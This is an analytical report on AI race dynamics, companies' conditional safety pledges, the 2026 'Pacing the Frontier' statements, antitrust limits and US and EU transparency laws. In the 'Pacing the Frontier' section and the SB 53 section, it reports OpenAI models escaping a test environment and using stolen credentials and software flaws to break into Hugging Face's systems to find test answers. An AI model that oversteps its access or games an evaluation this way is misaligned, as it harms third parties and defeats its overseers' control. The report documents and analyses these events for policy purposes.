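Laboratory games leave out bargaining, secret projects and governments that struggle to control their own companies. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, includes all three. Players act as the leaders of states and AI companies while facilitators run the game. It grew out of an earlier game that Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*. They had tested that game at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, and intended it both to explore possible futures and to train people and organizations to think about avoidable strategic mistakes.

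*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on facilitators' observations of 43 games over the four years to 2024. The facilitators describe AI races as destabilizing. Players could make international agreements, which was impossible in the two-player race. These agreements were a recurring theme, and so was the difficulty of making them last.

The facilitators count unexpected crises among the events that could dramatically alter the path of AI development in a game, and they regard international cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe. This gives some support to the idea that evidence of danger can change the payoffs enough to make restraint attractive. But the facilitators never replayed a game without the crisis, so they cannot tell whether players reached agreement because of the crisis, because they trusted each other or because one of them negotiated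 well.

The evidence also rests on the facilitators' experience of the games, and people tend to remember the most dramatic sessions best. Three of the paper's four authors had designed the earlier game. Facilitators who expect races may notice them more readily than quiet cooperation, and their rulings during play can nudge a game towards the outcome they expect.

We cannot use the Intelligence Rising games to estimate how likely cooperation is in the real world. The games shared designers, facilitators and many rules, so even an exact count of the agreements that held would describe only how people play Intelligence Rising. Also, a player who deploys a catastrophic system loses only a game, and may have deployed it to see what would happen.

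Such games can show that a sequence of events is plausible and reveal steps that a model has left out. A mathematical model of two states would not normally include companies that want something different from their own government, yet the facilitators list aligning corporate and national interests among the main challenges. Researchers could reasonably use the games to choose which mechanisms to test, then vary one at a time. For example, they could give some groups reliable inspections and have others rely on each side's word, while keeping the roles, rules and starting positions the same. They could then compare how often agreements formed and how long they lasted.

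## AI companies' promises, pauses and the slowdown calls of 2026

AI companies' written promises and their conduct in 2026 are better evidence than laboratory races and role-playing games of how much restraint the companies will accept alone, and what they want from others first. Participants in those races and games risk a few pounds at most, whereas the companies have had to decide whether to hold back when doing so could lose them customers, investors and their place among rivals.

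### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it may adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

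OpenAI decides whether these conditions hold. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless release could give all the others a reason to relax, much as the most reckless player in Polborn's model determines which restrictions can last. The condition about severe harm limits how far they could relax, but only if each company judges its own effect honestly. The clause applies only after a rival's public release, which everyone can see, so a rival that used a dangerous system only internally would not trigger it.

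Anthropic's promise originally looked firmer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stricter ones as models became more capable. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress moved faster than its safety procedures.

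Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are close for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic expects to continuously meet the standard it recommends to the industry for these models.

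The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do on its own is wider for AI that could automate research. Anthropic defines this for now as AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. It recommends that every developer of such a system make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. On its own, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, full logs of its critical development work and published reports, but says it cannot guarantee how safe AI this advanced would be.

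Under the policy, Anthropic also aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it is "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". A player in an assurance game would reason the same way. OpenAI's clause lets the company lower a high standard, whereas Anthropic's would raise its standard above what the company can do alone. Both clauses require reliable information about rivals' conduct.

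### Why Anthropic changed its policy

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, one of which was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

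Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it had a weak case because it was unsure whether its models had crossed one. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had the same difficulty when they did not know where the danger began, although Anthropic also had trouble measuring its own models.

The other reasons were an American political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements alone. The research organization RAND had said that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but concluded that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

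In the policy, Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened, and that it had applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and considered the burden reasonable. The company therefore withdrew its promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. The change shows that Anthropic expected a lone pause to be too damaging, but not what it would have done if the promise had required one.

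One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Its author acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the policy more binding than it was.

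That answers the charge that Anthropic broke a binding promise, but it also shows why the promise had limited influence on rivals. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm's restraint leads its competitors to slow down only if its commitment is credible. A commitment that lapses when competitors fail to match it gives them little reassurance. But a stricter pledge would have been no more credible if Anthropic expected to abandon it under pressure.

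Anthropic replaced the pause commitment partly with disclosure. It promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It also promised a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, and version 3.4 still lists the appendix on competitors.

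### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, had broken out of a test environment. They used stolen credentials and software flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and search for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI could not have given its rivals an accurate account of its conduct during those days, even if it had wanted to.

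On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

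The signatories were most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

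The statement included no request for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of slowing later, with a third party's support. Signing therefore committed a company to very little. On 3 September, sponsors of state AI safety laws made a more specific request in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), urging the companies to agree on a pacing framework that others could verify.

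### What the chief executives endorsed

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that a group of AI agents as badly misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

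Amodei thought that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He considered current models capable enough to study, and believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. It did not require companies to halt training.

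His plan had three steps:

| Step | What it would involve | Commitments in September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic committed itself at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | None |
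| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states | None |

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would provide information about companies' conduct, which companies would need before they could rely on one another to observe a speed limit.

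The replies came within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and called embedded evaluators a "great idea". Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of these endorsements specified a speed, a date or a penalty for going faster.

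OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were meanwhile discussing a body that could set common safety standards, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), which cited reporting by The Information. On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding".

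The signatories endorsed internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to manage them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that several of these practices were already in place. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But they wrote that every company was responsible for "developing its own technology safely" and left out the mutual limit on speed in Amodei's second step. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

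By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law requiring such evaluators, along with risk assessments, tests and audits. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier. Amodei said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. The September calls led to some new access for outsiders, but not to a joint limit binding any of the companies.

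### What OpenAI did alone

OpenAI twice paused part of its work without waiting for its rivals. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

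These pauses show that a company will accept some delay when it has a specific fault to fix and would suffer from another failure. A break-in by its own models exposes a developer to lawsuits and damages its reputation, so the developer bears part of the harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer can likewise hold back alone when the hazard is high enough.

But OpenAI paused after the danger had become visible, and the two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, whereas Amodei wanted an extra year or two. Much of the company's business also continued. On 29 September, during the second pause, OpenAI presented new products at its annual developer event. The same day, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside OpenAI, months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers.

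It is also unclear whether OpenAI's own rules required it to stop sooner. The company had pledged that if a system reached its "critical" risk level, it would pause development until it could build better controls. In July, several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face incident might have met that threshold. OpenAI did not confirm whether the incident had met it, but said it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted access to it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept a conditional promise when the company itself decides whether the condition has been met.

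The US government imposed other delays. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted access to finished models, not training. Still, they show that the government can make leading developers hold back a product at some commercial cost, even without settled rules.

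### The antitrust obstacle

A joint slowdown could break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. Felstead (2026) warns in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a coordinated pause could readily look like an agreement to restrict output, which is among the clearest examples of what the law prohibits.

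Such a case requires an agreement, so OpenAI could stop training on its own, as it did in August and September, without the same legal risk. A promise to stop if Anthropic also stops comes closer to an agreement. Reciprocal restraint, which players in an assurance game need, therefore carries more legal risk than a company's decision to stop alone.

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated largely through Amodei's essay and the public replies of 12 September. They argue that their subscriptions are worth less if the companies agree to make slower progress than they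 would under competition.

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged violation as a public agreement to "pace the frontier". The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, described AI as a threat that "could kill us all" and argued that profit-seeking companies should not control safety through private agreements. So far, the press has reported the filing of the case but no ruling.

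The endorsements are an odd basis for a conspiracy case because they contained little that the companies could enforce. A court might find that four executives endorsed an essay without agreeing among themselves on what to do. But the suit gives companies a reason to keep future promises vague, which would make those promises harder for rivals to trust.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, asking the government to help the companies talk, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could start work on safety without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. Their positions are compatible, since a company can admit evaluators on its own but needs its rivals' agreement to set a common limit on the pace of development.

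Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration portrayed the request as an attempt by established companies to protect themselves from competition.

Felstead had proposed narrower changes. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow a temporary, reviewable pause in response to a specific danger. The act gives joint research some protection from antitrust claims but excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could also copy the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which would help companies exchange warnings but would not by itself authorize a pause. Without new legislation, companies could ask the Department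 of Justice to review a particular plan before they adopted it.

Legal risk may already limit what companies learn about one another. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had released. Felstead suggests that fear of scrutiny might explain this, though companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased work.

### Is coordination easy?

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, argues that people have exaggerated the difficulty of coordination. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and all have money, influence and access to powerful people. If they agreed that they wanted a mutual pause, Grace thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to verify it. She also asks what exactly prevents them from negotiating with China's leader. She thinks they are not trying as hard as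 they could.

Grace wrote this in April. The events of September support part of her argument, because the four men endorsed the same direction in a single day after years of feuds. That agreement does not show that the rest would be easy, since the companies still had to define "slow", get legal permission and find a way to check compliance, while the White House rejected calls for regulation.

Grace also assumes that the four would want a mutual pause. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing its benefits, his belief that it can be built safely and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. Signatories of the July statement were likewise reluctant to pause immediately. The companies have therefore not paused partly because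 they do not want to, and complete trust in one another would not change that. Their failure to agree even on a slower pace is better evidence of a coordination problem.

Competition with China gives American AI companies a reason to limit any slowdown. Amodei argued in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. With a nine-month lead, for example, American companies could spend up to nine extra months on safety before a Chinese developer that had not slowed down caught up, but they could not use those months again for the next generation of models. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump adviser, was among those who warned that slowing down would let adversaries catch up.

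This argument implies that American companies can slow down only so far without China, but it does not rule out all restraint. OpenAI's pauses took less than four weeks. A lead of several months would have allowed a longer joint slowdown, so competition with China alone cannot explain why the companies set no limit. It could explain why they would not accept a limit without knowing when it would end.

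The evidence about investors is also mixed. Altman said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", and preferred to do its safety work as a private company. Yet OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors seem willing to tolerate warnings and short delays, but no company has asked them to accept a year of slower growth, so it is unknown whether they would.

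### Does coordination protect incumbents?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slower pace. Even if his concern is genuine, a leading company may design rules that preserve its lead.

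Signatories have defended their motives. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, writes that everyone he knows who signed the July statement is sincere. His account bears on the claim that safety warnings are just marketing, but a sincere proposal can still keep out competitors. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

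Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on the rule. A rule that slows work only on the most advanced systems would help smaller developers catch up, because they could continue at full speed. Requiring expensive audits of every developer would favor large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. In its policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but the companies have not agreed on a rule whose effects could be tested.

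Sacks proposed another test on the night of 12 September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to limit the pace of frontier development without waiting for the government, and wrote that a refusal would show their calls to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. But a sincere company might also refuse if it expected its rivals to keep racing. A more revealing test would be whether the companies accepted a common limit that outsiders enforced and that let smaller rivals catch up.

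## What AI companies publish, by choice and by law

AI companies publish a good deal about their models, and California has required some of this disclosure since January 2026. Little of what they publish shows rivals whether a company is holding back.

### What companies volunteer

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major AI companies out of 100 each year for what they reveal about their flagship models, on topics including training data, risk mitigation and economic impact (Stanford University, 2025). For the December 2025 edition, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on themselves, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index's researchers prepared reports for six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

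AI companies' average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index's questions in 2025. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, which took it from slightly above the average to ten points below. A test that became harder for every company would not explain why Meta fell further than the average.

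Companies reveal least about what goes into building a model, such as data, labour and computing power. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they averaged 46 per cent on these "upstream" questions in 2024, compared with 61 per cent on questions about the model itself and 65 per cent on its distribution and use. In the 2025 index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many upstream points as the other nine. Upstream facts are largely capability information. They would help a rival copy a model or estimate how good the next one will be, so a company in a close race has a reason to hide them.

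The scores also show that the industry is far from the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, in which each company discloses to avoid being taken for a worse one. IBM scored highest, and the top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The Index's researchers infer that these five have an incentive to avoid a low score but little reason to stand out. Scores also depend partly on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A high score therefore shows that a company answered many questions, but doesn't establish that it is careful.

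In 2023, leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information and a rubric to score how well each company had kept its commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent.

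A low score might mean that a company broke its promise, or only that the company never described how it kept the promise. The researchers blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and included no way to monitor them or inform the public. Developers made a more specific promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, when they agreed to publish safety frameworks. By September 2025, California's legislature considered such frameworks an industry best practice, but found that some developers' reporting was still inconsistent or insufficient.

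### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have since required the largest developers to have safety frameworks. Most of the wording of the New York and Illinois laws comes from California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained one or started to, and a "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws concern catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

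The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, and fines are for breaching the Act itself.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
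| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 |
| Public documents | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk |
| Confidential documents | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Full framework and model reports |
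| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incidents also go to the Attorney General | EU AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | Same, but auditors see the full documents | Security details and commercial secrets |
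| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the civil penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

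Most of the information about companies' conduct goes to governments. Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from public records laws, and the states' annual reports will give only anonymous totals. This resembles the confidential channel in Ding's model, which lets a laboratory report a danger without showing a rival that it is ahead. But the confidentiality also prevents a company considering restraint from using the reports to check on a particular competitor. Competitors can read each other's published frameworks and see when they change, because a company that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, California's law could require it to explain the change but not to keep the commitment.

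Illinois comes closest to verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor with no financial interest in the company to check each year whether the company has followed the disclosure rules and its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an audit, and that New York has no whistleblower provisions. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees who assess or manage these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law, which gives officials a source besides the company.

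The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required reasonable safeguards and barred models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The amendment published by the New York State Senate (2026) replaced those provisions with disclosure requirements much like California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation can cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

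### SB 53's first year

The best-known test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

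Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

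A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage could therefore qualify only as the last kind. New York and Illinois copied this definition, so if their officials read it as California's did, their 72-hour deadlines would not have led to an earlier report about Hugging Face.

The state might still have been able to act under SB 53, which also penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks. Only the Attorney General can seek that penalty. If OpenAI's pledge to pause at its "critical" risk level was part of its framework, the Attorney General could ask a court to decide whether the incident had triggered the pledge. This is an improvement on a voluntary promise, which only the company that made it can enforce.

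The public has no official count of the incidents that companies reported in 2026. California's first anonymous summary of these reports is due from 1 January 2027, as is a summary of whistleblowers' reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. In its account, the state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose how they do it, and government bodies check their claims. The paper concludes that California still needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

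### How a mandate helps, and how it can fail

A legal requirement to publish can help when no developer wants to go first. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to publish their safety results. If both publish, each gains 1 from greater public trust. If neither does, both get 0. If only one publishes, it loses 1, while its rival gains 2 by learning from the results and giving nothing away. Each developer does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. An expected penalty above 1 for silence makes publishing the better choice in either case, and neither developer has to trust the other. Rewards for voluntary warnings, by contrast, leave each developer to decide whether to give one.

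The penalty has to be large enough to deter companies, though. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales, and the share is far smaller for the leading developers. If hiding a bad result until after a launch were worth $20 million, a $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were sure to be fined. Companies may obey anyway because they fear bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter laws. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover gives them a stronger financial reason to obey.

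Companies can also publish the required documents while disclosing very little. Since they write their own frameworks and face penalties for breaking them, a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. A promise to stop training when a model passes a named test is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations". California requires companies to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it, which gives officials somewhat more grounds to object. An Illinois auditor could confirm that a company had fully followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

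For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants federal agencies to set minimum safety standards. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments have merit, but they suit different aims. Disclosure can help governments learn which safeguards work. It gives rivals a reason to hold back only if companies make commitments specific enough for outsiders to check, and a law that penalizes broken promises without requiring specific ones discourages companies from making such commitments.

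### The threshold of 10^26 operations

California's legislators expected SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations to cover the leading AI companies. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, companies that train models at that scale were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the most advanced systems. Critics of SB 1047 had already warned that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

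In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. If the states' method of counting gives the same totals, those models are not "frontier models" under any of the three laws, so Anthropic does not have to publish transparency reports when releasing them, apply its legally required framework to them or report incidents involving them. California and Illinois do encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

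Anthropic itself could still be covered by the laws. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer if it has ever trained a frontier model or started to train one with enough computing power, so a single large model is enough. Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has at least one. Illinois's definition uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of", so it may not cover a company that trained one large model in the past and has since built only smaller ones.

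We also cannot be sure that Kaplan counted operations the way the laws do. All three laws add the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a base model took 8 × 10^25 operations and later training took 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the finished model is covered, although neither stage passed the threshold alone. The definitions do not mention the computing power that a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one. A developer could argue that it need not count this, even if the smaller model gained most of its ability from that data.

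The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the American threshold and above the European one. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power as posing systemic risk. But a lower threshold would not solve the problem of verification. Companies tend to withhold how much computing power they use for training, and without that figure outsiders cannot tell which models the law covers.

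The American thresholds will not adjust automatically. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, considering whether outsiders can verify them. The legislature would have to pass any change. New York's and Illinois's first official reports, which may recommend updates, are due in 2028 and 2029. A test based on measured capabilities would track danger more closely, but it would be harder to apply before training, when a developer needs to know whether the rules will cover its model.

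### What federal bills would add

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
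| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The shared powers above, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models cause to third parties, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to solve the coordination problem. Its evaluators could see what companies were doing, and the regulator could impose the common speed limit that the companies did not agree on in September. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and Amodei feared that AI agents might become able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

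A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would set up a federal framework and, for three years, block state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced the draft when Newsweek reported on new California bills covering recursive self-improvement and independent oversight of frontier developers. If Congress passed it unchanged, it might conflict with some of those bills' rules on how companies test and control their models.

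## What AI companies show to rivals and outside assessors

Transparency laws let AI companies keep most facts about their unreleased systems from rivals, but since 2025 several companies have shown sensitive information to competitors, evaluators or governments. We expect a company to do this when sharing the information does it little harm, when a rival offers something similar in return, or when the recipient will keep it confidential. At least one of these conditions held in almost every case below. The closest to an exception is OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish its pretraining record.

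### OpenAI's loss curve

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Reinforcement learning then trains them to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gave the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent and 0.11 for 90 per cent, so lower is better. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

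According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, developers can measure perplexity throughout training, before ordinary benchmarks become useful. A loss curve therefore gives early evidence of how capable a company's next models will be, and companies rarely publish one.

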